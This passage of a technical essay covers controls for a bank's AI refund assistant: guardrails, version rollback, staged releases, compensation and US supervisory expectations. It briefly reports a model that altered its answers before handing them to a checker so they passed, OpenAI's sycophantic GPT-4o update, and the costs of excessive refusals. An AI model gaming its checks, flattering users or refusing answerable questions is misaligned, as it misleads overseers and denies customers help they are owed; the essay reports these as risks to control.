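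Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold its logic-based checker for policy answers since August 2025, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* presents the service as a conservative guardrail that fails to approve some correct answers so that few wrong ones get through, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that customers would receive 99% of correct replies. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the bank's own software decides whether to send the reply, have the model rewrite it or ask the customer a question.

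The bank should give the checker the exact text of the draft. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model passed answers to the checking programs. In 23 cases, the model altered the answer before passing it on, and the altered version passed a test that the original would have failed. Putting formal rules into the prompt, as *VERAFI* (2025) does with financial rules, avoids the delay of a separate check. But it relies on the model following those rules, so it can't support the third premise.

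Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories, such as "contains financial advice". *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on requests that broke or complied with financial policies. Amazon's filter scored 0.68 and 0.67 on two of the policy documents, where 1 means catching every violation with no false alarms. Newer filters may do better, and these scores cover customers' requests, not replies. Filters can also block a great deal of legitimate conversation, as happened to Bhardwaj with a platform filter.

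### Rewriting, refusing and handing over

When a check rejects a draft, the software can ask the model for a new one. This works well for accidental faults but poorly for questions that tend to produce a violation. Clause 8 forbids product recommendations. Suppose a customer asks which loan would stop her overdraft fees, the model recommends one in every draft, and the judge misses one recommendation in ten. With one draft, a recommendation has a 10% chance of reaching her. If the judge's misses are independent, allowing up to five drafts raises that chance to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, because each new draft is another chance for the judge to miss the violation. The bank should therefore allow one or two new drafts and then hand the conversation to staff.

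Handing over every rejected draft immediately would be safer but expensive. Suppose 20 drafts in 1,000 recommend a product, and the judge catches 18 of them but also wrongly rejects 49 (5%) of the good drafts. At one million replies a month, that makes 67,000 hand-overs, nearly three-quarters of them unnecessary.

A model can also decline to answer when the documents in its prompt don't contain the answer. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue et al., 2026) measured how often models declined on 258 questions from three financial institutions, including some that couldn't be answered from the passages supplied. The base model, Gemma 3, replied "I don't know" to 4.3% of the questions. After training in which 22% of the examples had no answer, it did so for 12.0%. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, declined 20.2%.

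The researchers, whose company supplies the trained model to banks, call a refusal rate of 4.3% unsafe and one of 20.2% excessive, but their own results are less clear. The base model scored highest, at 0.964, on a measure that combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions that get an answer. The trained model scored 0.936 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.900. More refusals are worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs the bank considerably more than a missing one, which is plausible for a question about a fee but less so for one about branch opening hours. If each of the refund assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations contained one such question, a refusal rate of 20.2% would send 16,400 more customers to staff than a rate of 12.0%. At five minutes each, that is work for about nine people.

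### Which clauses these methods can secure

Five of the ten clauses in the refund contract limit what a reply may contain.

| Clause | Strongest control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct fees | Software fills in every amount; a rule rejects amounts in free text | The model picks the wrong fee, or the schedule is out of date |
| 5. No unconfirmed refunds | Refund templates become available only after confirmation | Free text hints that a refund is coming |
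| 6. Account data | The model receives no account data before the identity check, and never another customer's | An impostor passes the check |
| 8. No product advice | No template recommends a product; a judge model reads free text | The judge misses a recommendation or withholds a good reply |
| 9. No blame, mockery or pressure | Staff approve the templates; a judge model reads free text | A polite template appears at the wrong moment |

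The control for clause 6 withholds account data from the model until ordinary software has completed the identity check. This is safer than searching replies for leaked data, because a model can't reveal an account number it has never received, except by an unlikely guess.

Constraints give limited help with clauses 7 and 10, which require the assistant to pass on complaints and requests to speak to a person. A schema can make the model fill in a field such as "Is the customer complaining?" with every reply, and software can open a case whenever the answer is yes, but the model can still answer wrongly.

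The third premise is therefore strong for sentences that software writes and weak for sentences that the model writes. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a similar division for regulated industries, with structure to prevent steps out of order and separate checks for errors of meaning. Tone belongs with the errors of meaning, because no grammar can separate a kind sentence from a condescending one. AWS likewise advises financial firms that formal reasoning does not suit subjective decisions.

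A reply can also mislead without containing anything false. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) shows why a logic-based checker would approve some of these replies. Suppose a customer is already entitled to a refund, and the assistant writes, "If you switch to our premium account, the bank will refund your $30 fee." In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so the sentence passes. The customer will reasonably conclude that she has to switch to get the refund. Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list what a reader would infer from a statement, so that the checker can test those inferences too. In this example, the checker would find it false that she gets no refund unless she switches. They have not tested the proposal and acknowledge that the model could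 invent inferences nobody would draw.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because a checker compares what the reply contains with what the bank knows. If the bank knows that it must disclose something, a template can include it every time. In the CXBench task about an unauthorised payment, for example, a fixed paragraph could tell the customer to confirm her report in writing and give her the address. But the bank has no template for a case nobody foresaw. The customer whose wages arrived late through the bank's fault gets a reply in which every sentence is true and every figure comes from the ledger, but it doesn't mention that the bank caused all three fees.

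## Changing and rolling back versions

The bank can write a clause for the customer whose wages arrived late, requiring the assistant to send such cases to staff. To implement the clause, the bank has to change the prompt or the software around the model, which may also alter conversations unrelated to late wages. The fourth premise in the case for behaviour contracts is that the bank can then restore an earlier, safer version. To do that, the bank needs to know everything that makes up a version.

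### What a version includes

The model's name doesn't identify a version, as a case from spring 2026 shows. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users complained that the agent had gotten worse, but businesses that connected directly to the same models saw no change.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
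| The default amount of reasoning before an answer fell from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Software meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour, cleared it at every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | The agent lost track of its reasons and repeated itself |
| A new line in the prompt limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Results on one evaluation fell by 3% |

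The second and third changes passed all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The complaints were also hard to interpret, because each change affected different users at different times, and the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic found the effect of the prompt line only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

A bank should therefore treat the whole release bundle as the version. The bundle consists of the model snapshot, the prompt, the settings, the documents, the tools, the filters and the contract. A change to any of them creates a new version number, which every trace carries. In the refund assistant, a bug like Anthropic's second one could delete the start of a conversation, including the customer's complaint. If the payments team changed its refund tool to take amounts in cents, a call for 30 would pay 30 cents instead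 of $30, even though nobody had changed the model or the prompt.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can also change the model without telling the bank. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The bank should therefore ask for a dated snapshot rather than just a model name.

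Even a model whose weights (its internal numbers) are public can change when another company runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 connections to models from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and its probability, which costs very little, and software looked for shifts larger than the usual variation. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. The method can detect a change but can't determine whether the answers got worse.

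Ordinary monitoring of error messages and response times would miss most such changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that, after an unannounced update, sometimes fails to recommend non-stop flights first. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern. The paper recommends running a fixed set of test prompts continuously. For the refund assistant, a nightly run of a few hundred conversations would show a large change by the next morning, though a small one could take weeks to detect.

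*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes treating a rented model like any other software component, with automatic tests that an update must pass before the bank adopts it. This works if the bank uses a fixed snapshot, because it chooses when to move to the next one. If the bank uses a model name that the provider can redirect to a new version, the update reaches customers before the bank can test it. The bank's compliance documents may then also name a different model from the one that answers customers, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

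A snapshot doesn't keep the provider's servers unchanged either. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in the software that picks tokens had caused random anomalies, but only when the servers processed requests in batches of certain sizes. A bank using a dated snapshot could have had the same problem.

### The same version can give different answers

Restoring a bundle restores the chance of each answer, not the answers themselves. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how often five models repeat themselves on financial work. (Their "drift" is a difference between runs of the same request, unlike the gradual drift within one session.) Each model had three tasks:

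- answer questions from the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, with a citation
- write a short client message with a fixed disclaimer
- turn a question into a query for an invented financial database

The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times with the same settings and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched.

| Model and size in billions of parameters | Annual reports, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 | Database query, temperature 0 | Client message, temperature 0 |
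|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8) | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium (over 40) | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The annual-report task is closest to the refund assistant's work, because the model answers from retrieved passages. A slightly higher temperature also did the most damage on this task. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and that poor repeatability is inherent in the design of very large models.

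The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. With 16 runs, a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as 81%. Only one or two models represent each size, and they come from different makers. The smallest model ran on a local machine, while the others ran on IBM's cloud service, so differences in serving software could explain much of the pattern. Both researchers work at IBM, whose Granite model is one of the two they recommend.

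A bank would also need to adapt their measures for its contract. Exact matching counts a moved comma as a difference, though it matters little to a customer. Their check on facts tolerates a 5% difference in figures, so it would accept $31.50 for a $30 fee. They acknowledge that neither measure shows whether an answer is correct.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, provides the strongest evidence against a limit on model size. The company asked a model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the engineers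 changed how the server does its arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This happens because the order in which a server adds rounded numbers depends on the batch. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Servers change the order with the load to run faster. The same batch always gives the same result, but a bank can't control how many other customers' requests are in it. The fix makes the server add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the load.

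That fix was slow at first. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved version. *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that a single request needing repeatable arithmetic could cut a server's output by 56%, because every request processed with it had to use the slower method. According to *Vosti* (2026), changing the arithmetic alone may not be enough, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier work can also alter results.

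In *Detent*, published in November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed most of the delay caused by making output repeatable. They showed that a change in load alone altered a standard server's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. Their software holds constant only the choices that depend on load. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard server, compared with roughly 1.6 to 10 times for existing repeatable modes. One 70-billion-parameter model they tested gave repeatable output on four processors. Repeatability is guaranteed only while the hardware, the serving software and the fixed choices stay the same.

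A bank that runs its own model could use this to reproduce a disputed answer exactly, which helps an investigation. Whether a bank can do this with a rented model depends on the provider. But the refund contract does not require identical wording, so the bank can judge a restored version by its violation rates even if no two replies match.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Suppose the bank wants to move the refund assistant to a newer snapshot. It begins by replaying past cases. Software gives the new version the messages from stored conversations, along with the account data and tool results recorded at the time, and compares what it does with what the old version did. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of the difference:

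D = probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same request

The outcomes could be answering, refunding, declining and handing over to staff. If 80 of 2,000 replayed requests end differently, D is 4%. Part of that may be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of an older OpenAI model gave a different answer on a second attempt in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases, depending on the comparison. The bank should also run the old version twice. If those two runs end differently for 2.5% of requests, most of the 4% is ordinary variation.

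D only shows staff which cases to read, since a change may be an improvement. It also misses a wrong fee introduced by the new version if both versions answered. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a correctness check, and adds a set of fresh cases to the fixed set so that the team can't tune the assistant to known tests.

If the prompt and the model change at the same time, the bank should first test each change alone, as *AI Assurance* recommends, and then test both together. Separate tests help find the cause of a fault, but only the combined test can reveal a fault that neither change produces by itself.

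Replay works less well in longer conversations because once the new version asks a question the old one didn't, the customer's recorded next message no longer fits. The bank can compare one reply at a time, always starting from the recorded history, or use a simulated customer for the rest of the conversation.

The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives a copy of each live message and software stores its replies without sending them. This tests the new version on today's customers instead of last month's. Its refund calls must go to a simulated payment system, since otherwise an eligible customer would get her $30 twice. Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the new replies, because they never see them.

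The bank then gives the new version a small share of live traffic, say 5%. It should assign customers to a version at random and keep each customer on the same one, so that she doesn't get different explanations on different days. The other 95% provide a comparison. If a new fee causes many difficult questions, violations will probably rise in both groups.

### Choosing the trigger

Like any other consequence in the contract, the number of violations that ends a release is something the bank should choose in advance. At 5% of traffic, the new version handles 10,000 conversations a month. If the old version breaks a clause in 0.1% of conversations, the bank expects 10 violations, and it expects 20 if the new version is twice as bad. When violations are rare and independent, the probability of exactly n follows the Poisson formula:

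P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

Here λ is the expected number. Adding up the probabilities shows how each possible trigger would perform over a month.

| Return to the old version at | False alarm if the rate is unchanged | Detection if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 14 violations | 14% | 93% |
| 16 violations | 5% | 84% |
| 20 violations | 0.3% | 53% |

With a trigger of 16, the bank can check the count every day without raising the 5% false-alarm rate, because the count never falls and any month that reaches 16 also ends at 16 or more. A version that is ten times as bad would usually reach the trigger within about five days, but one that is twice as bad takes most of the month. That wait is acceptable because a doubled rate adds only about 10 violations a month at 5% of traffic, compared with 200 after a full release.

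The count must include only violations that staff have confirmed. A judge model that wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would raise about 200 false alarms in this group, so a trigger of 16 unconfirmed alarms would go off on the second or third day even if the new version made no violations. Reading the alarms takes about 17 hours a month. Violations that share a cause, such as an outdated document, occur in clusters, which makes false alarms more common than the formula predicts.

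For hard clauses, the bank can't wait for 16 violations. Clause 6 forbids revealing another customer's data. If the old version did this once in 200,000 conversations, the bank would expect 0.05 leaks in 10,000 conversations, and the chance of even one would be about 5%. A single leak is serious harm and also fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse, so the bank should send all traffic back to the old version at once. A month without a leak is much weaker evidence that the new version is no worse, because a version that leaked ten times as often would still have a 61% chance of no leaks in a month.

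A single breach should have a milder effect when the old version also sometimes breaks the clause. About 200 of the 10,000 conversations contain a complaint. An assistant that misses one complaint in 200, the most the bank allows, would miss one a month on average and would have at least one miss in 63% of months. If each miss ended the release, the bank could hardly ever change anything. Instead, the bank can stop increasing the new version's share after the first miss until someone has read the trace. Staff open the missing case in the meantime.

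### Rolling back and the alternatives

Rollback is one of four responses to a bad release, and the bank may need several at once.

| Response | What the bank does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Sends traffic to an earlier release bundle | The earlier bundle's own faults |
| Switching off | Stops the assistant | Customers who still need an answer |
| Fallback | Gives the work to staff or a simpler system | Queues, or requests that the simpler system can't handle |
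| Compensation | Repairs what the faulty version has already done | Effects that nobody can reverse |

Switching the assistant off is the fastest option, and it works even if nobody knows what is wrong. But at five minutes per conversation, serving the refund assistant's customers would take about 110 full-time staff, whom the bank has probably moved to other work. A simpler system could do some of their work, perhaps by showing the fee and the rule from a template, taking the customer's request, and leaving the refund for staff to handle the next day.

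OpenAI changed the system prompt and then rolled back the model after a bad update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on April 25, 2025, and made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

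The rollback worked, but the tests before release had missed the problem. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, partly because people tend to like being agreed with. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A bank could make the same mistake with a pilot that measures customer ratings, since customers would probably give excellent ratings to an assistant that refunds every fee. The bank needs to count violations of the contract, and it should let an experienced reviewer stop a release without numerical evidence.

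At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, an attempt to roll back a software update made things worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to install it on one of eight servers. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. A change in 2005 had also disabled the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

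When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders with nothing to stop it. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order doesn't divide the loss between the original fault and the attempt to fix it.

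Knight's staff restored the old software without restoring the conditions in which it had been safe. Disconnecting the system would have stopped new orders whatever the cause, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

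The refund bank can draw three precautions from this. A program can confirm that every server reports the same bundle number before and after a change. One named person on each shift should have authority to switch the assistant off without a meeting. If money is leaving the bank wrongly, staff should stop payments before looking for the cause.

### When the old version no longer fits

The bank may want to return to a snapshot that the provider has retired, and it can't keep a copy of a model it rents. *AI Assurance* notes that providers announce retirements, unlike quiet updates, but the notice period depends on the provider and on the cloud platform that supplies the model, so the bank has to check the terms for its own account. Supervisors are also interested in notice of supplier changes.

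Even 90 days' notice can be too short. If replay and shadow running take two weeks, the pilot 30 days and the wider release another two weeks, the change takes 58 days. If a candidate fails at the end of its pilot, on day 44, only 46 days remain for a second attempt, which would also need 58. The bank should therefore begin testing a replacement before the provider announces a date, and keep ready a second bundle that uses another company's model. Running an open model on its own servers would remove the deadline, but the bank would then have to maintain old software and the hardware it needs.

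An old version may be unsafe even if it is still available, because the bank replaced it for a reason, such as missing too many complaints in Spanish. If the new version reveals account data, the bank should still go back to the old one, but it should send Spanish-language conversations to staff until it has a version without either fault. A list of known defects stored with each bundle lets the person on duty quickly see which faults a rollback would bring back.

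The bank's policies and fees will also have changed. Suppose the refund limit fell from $50 to $40 in June, and the bank returns to a bundle from May. That bundle contains the old limit and fee schedule, so restoring it exactly would make the assistant apply outdated rules. The bank has to combine May's snapshot and prompt with June's policy and contract, a combination it may never have tested. Knight had a similar mismatch when it ran old software on orders marked for the new software. Testing the standby bundle every night with the current documents and tools would find most such conflicts before the bank has to use the bundle.

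Stored information can also bring back a fault after a rollback. If the new version wrote "customer accepts a partial refund" in the notes of customers who had not agreed to one, the old version will read those notes and act on them. The bank can find the suspect notes by their version number and remove them. Conversations already in progress contain the faulty version's replies, and a model tends to stay consistent with the text in its prompt, so it is safer to hand those conversations to staff and send only new ones to the restored version.

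After restoring the old version, the bank repeats the replay tests and watches the violation counts as it would for any release. Rollback is most dependable while the old version still handles most of the traffic, because the bank only has to redirect the remaining 5% and the documents and tools have had little time to change. The fourth premise is strong in those weeks, but it becomes weaker the longer the bank waits and covers only future conversations.

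### Repairing what has already happened

Restoring the old version doesn't recover a refund that the new version paid by mistake. Database researchers met a similar problem with long tasks. A database can normally cancel an unfinished operation as if it had never begun, but only by keeping other programs away from the data until the end, which isn't practical if the task takes hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). They divide the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and give each step a compensating action C₁, C₂, … that undoes its meaning. If the task fails after step j, the system runs

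Cⱼ, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

so that it repairs the latest step first.

To refund a $30 fee, a bank might open a refund case, credit the account, and tell the customer. If it then finds that she wasn't eligible, the compensating actions are to send a correction, take back the $30, and close the case with a note. These don't fully undo the refund, because the customer has read the first message and may have spent the money. If her balance is $10, taking back $30 would overdraw the account and could trigger another $30 fee. The compensating action needs its own tests and its own rules, such as never causing a fee.

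A bank cannot always reverse a payment. A fee refund stays in an account at the bank, so the bank can reverse the entry if the law and the account terms allow. If an assistant sends money to another bank through an instant-payment system, the transfer is often final, and the bank can only ask the recipient to return it. Steps that nobody can reverse should therefore come last, after all the checks. Kaul and colleagues have each service declare which of its actions are reversible, and they count it as a failure if an agent chooses an irreversible action when a reversible one would do. The refund bank could show a doubtful refund as pending for a day before paying it, although eligible customers would then wait a day too.

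Compensation can also fail halfway. If the software takes back the $30, stops and then restarts, it could take the money again. Giving each repair a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once prevents this. Ordinary software and staff should carry out the repairs, not the assistant whose error made them necessary.

Reclaiming money isn't always worthwhile. The 340 double refunds in the earlier example cost the bank $10,200 at $30 each. Recovering them would take 170 hours of staff time, at half an hour per customer, and would upset people who had done nothing wrong, so the bank may prefer to absorb the loss.

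Customers who received too little are harder to find, because a refund the assistant wrongly refused leaves no entry in the ledger. The bank can select every trace with the faulty version's number and run the eligibility rule on each request the assistant declined. It then pays the customers who qualified, without waiting for them to ask. If the assistant quoted a wrong fee, staff send a correction. A customer who moved her savings because of that answer may have lost more than the fee, and the bank will learn of it only if she replies.

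## When a violation becomes an operational-risk event

A bank that reclaims a wrong refund or corrects a wrong fee also has to record what happened. Its operational-risk staff keep a database of failures that cost money or could have, and use it to decide which controls need work. Recording every violation of the refund assistant's contract there would make the serious ones hard to find among thousands of trivial entries, but if the bank recorded only losses, it would learn of each weakness after losing money. The bank also needs to know how violations turn into losses to test the fifth premise in the case for contracts, that fewer violations lead to smaller losses.

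### From violation to loss

A violation is any observed behaviour that breaks a clause. It is a near miss if only luck or a late check prevented a loss. It is an incident if it affects a customer, an account or a legal duty, so that somebody has to put it right. It is a loss event if it costs the bank money, for example through compensation, a fine or a payment the bank can't recover.

The Basel Committee's rules on loss data define seven event types, and two cover most of what a refund assistant can do wrong. "Clients, products and business practices" covers failures to meet a professional obligation to customers, including poor disclosure and breaches of privacy. "Execution, delivery and process management" covers failed transactions and processes, and the committee's examples include missed deadlines and misoperation of a model or system.

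| What the assistant did | What followed | Place on the scale | Basel event type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for a refund before searching the policy | Software refused the call; the customer qualified and got her $30 after the search | Violation only | None |
| Called for a refund of an ineligible $30 fee while the ledger check was out of order | A clerk happened to notice and cancelled the payment | Near miss | Execution, delivery and process management |
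| Missed a complaint | Staff found it the next day and opened a case before the legal deadline | Incident | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Told a customer that the overdraft fee was $25 | She relied on the answer, paid $30, and the bank gave her $5 back | Loss event | Clients, products and business practices |

Near misses, incidents and loss events belong in the operational-risk records. The refused refund call belongs only in the contract's own figures, because the customer was entitled to the money and the control worked. If the payment software lets such a call through, the bank should record a near miss, even if the customer was entitled to the refund. US examiners may take a similar view. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC says that activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as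 a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

Banks define near misses differently. Under a broad definition, software that blocks 100 ineligible refund calls a month would lead to 100 separate reports, and nobody would learn anything from them. It makes more sense to count routine blocks and write a report only when the intended control failed and something else prevented the loss.

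The event type depends on the cause as well as the outcome. A wrong refund of $30 is a process failure if the model misread the ledger, but external fraud if the customer invented a story to get it. An hour-long outage of the assistant would fall under a third type, business disruption and system failures. Because none of the seven types is "AI", losses from one assistant are spread across several types. The OCC doesn't ask banks to add up their AI risks, but a bank that records the release bundle number with each event can do so in a few minutes.

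### How small errors become one large event

Suppose the fee rises from $25 to $30 but the policy library keeps the old schedule, so the assistant misinforms 20,000 customers in a month. If one in ten of them later pays the fee and the bank refunds each the $5 difference, the refunds cost $10,000. Sending a correction letter to all 20,000, at $2 each, costs another $40,000, so the letters account for most of the $50,000 total. If the bank had found the mistake after one day, it would have written to about 670 customers and spent about $1,700 in total.

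The Basel rules let banks leave events below €20,000 out of the loss data they use for capital calculations. If staff enter many small losses from the same cause separately, none of them may appear in that data. If staff enter them as one event, the total can exceed the threshold. The bank can group losses this way reliably only if the traces show which document each wrong answer came from.

Errors with a shared cause also make losses less predictable, even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose two assistants each misquote a fee to 200 customers a month on average. The first makes independent mistakes in 0.1% of conversations, so its monthly total has a standard deviation of about 14. The second normally makes none, but each month has a 1% chance of a fault that affects 20,000 customers, so its standard deviation is about 1,990. The second assistant would probably have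 the better record for years, but it could then make a hundred times the first one's usual number of errors in a single month.

### Violation counts as risk indicators

A risk indicator is a figure that a bank watches because it tends to move before losses do. It needs limits, and each limit needs an action that somebody has agreed to in advance. The refund assistant's bank might choose these:

| Indicator | Usual level | The owner investigates at | The bank restricts the assistant at |
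|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed missed complaints in a month | 10 | 16 | 21: every conversation with a sign of dissatisfaction goes to staff |
| Ineligible refund calls blocked in a month | 100 | 150 | 500: staff take over all refunds |
| Customers given the same wrong fee | 0 | 2 | 10: the assistant stops quoting that fee |
| Time from the start of a fault to its discovery | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days: no new version goes live until the bank knows why |

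The first row uses the same trigger of 16 as the release test, so a healthy assistant, whose monthly count averages 10, triggers a needless investigation less than once a year. Its count reaches the upper limit of 21 by chance in only about 0.2% of months, so that limit almost never restricts it.

A rise in blocked refund calls can reveal a problem before it shows up in losses. Suppose the ledger check wrongly passes one ineligible call in 1,000. If the model makes about 100 ineligible calls a month, the bank pays one $30 refund in error roughly every ten months. If a new prompt makes the model send ten times as many ineligible calls, the expected loss rises to about $30 a month, which is too little to stand out in the accounts. Blocked calls, however, rise from about 100 a month to about 1,000. The number of blocked calls also shows roughly how many ineligible refunds the bank would pay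 each month if the check failed completely.

An average can hide a rare disaster. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists monitoring of both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. The monthly count of an event such as a customer data leak is nearly always zero, so the bank needs a different indicator, such as how often the assistant requested data that its software had to withhold.

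The figures also rise when the bank installs a better detector, because it finds more violations in the same conversations. A manager whose bonus depends on the count therefore has a reason not to install one. The bank can measure a new detector's effect by running it over old traces before comparing this month's count with last month's.

### What US supervisors ask

US bank supervisors issued two relevant documents in 2026, and neither creates new requirements. In April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes ordinary rule-based software, so it doesn't cover the payment check that limits refunds. The OCC says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance, and that the agencies plan to request information about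 banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers have to settle the problems of agentic AI by themselves.

The second document, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), fills part of that gap. It announced a framework on November 4 for examiners who look at banks' AI. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly. It groups the 16 components under six pillars, and some components fall under more than one. The refund contract could supply evidence for each pillar.

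| Pillar | What examiners consider | What the refund contract can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | The clauses and the list of permitted tool calls |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | The split into hard and soft clauses; the $50 limit |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The checks in the payment software |
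| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The owner of each clause; the monthly figures |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | Release triggers, the standby bundle and compensation |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Test results, traces and staff reviews |

**Permitted use** comes closest to the idea of a behaviour contract. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what data it can access, and when a person must review or suspend it. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". The firm's own example is a customer-service agent that may answer questions about accounts but may not waive fees or issue refunds. The invented assistant does what that agent may not do, so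 its bank should expect to be asked why.

The OCC distinguishes human approval before an action takes effect from active monitoring by someone who can step in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, a supervisor who approves a refund every 20 seconds has the authority to intervene but probably lacks enough information.

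A bank may document and test how it would suspend AI systems that are more autonomous or have serious consequences, continue the work and recover. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists "kill switches" for agents that act incorrectly among the framework's themes. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* includes procedures to reverse harmful actions, and the OCC treats reversibility as a factor in a use's risk. This is a good reason to limit the refund assistant to credits within the bank.

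According to the same National Law Review article, the framework also covers changes to a vendor's AI functions, notice of AI-related incidents, and responsibility for model errors and harm to customers. Steptoe notes that validating a model once may not be enough when a third party can modify it. The OCC imposes no new duty here, so a bank that wants 90 days' notice before its provider retires a model snapshot still has to negotiate it.

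The framework also addresses the assistant's most common fault. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC on invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. After such a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each customer, and have someone independent check that the repair is complete. For the outdated fee schedule, that means tracing all 20,000 customers, including those who never complained.

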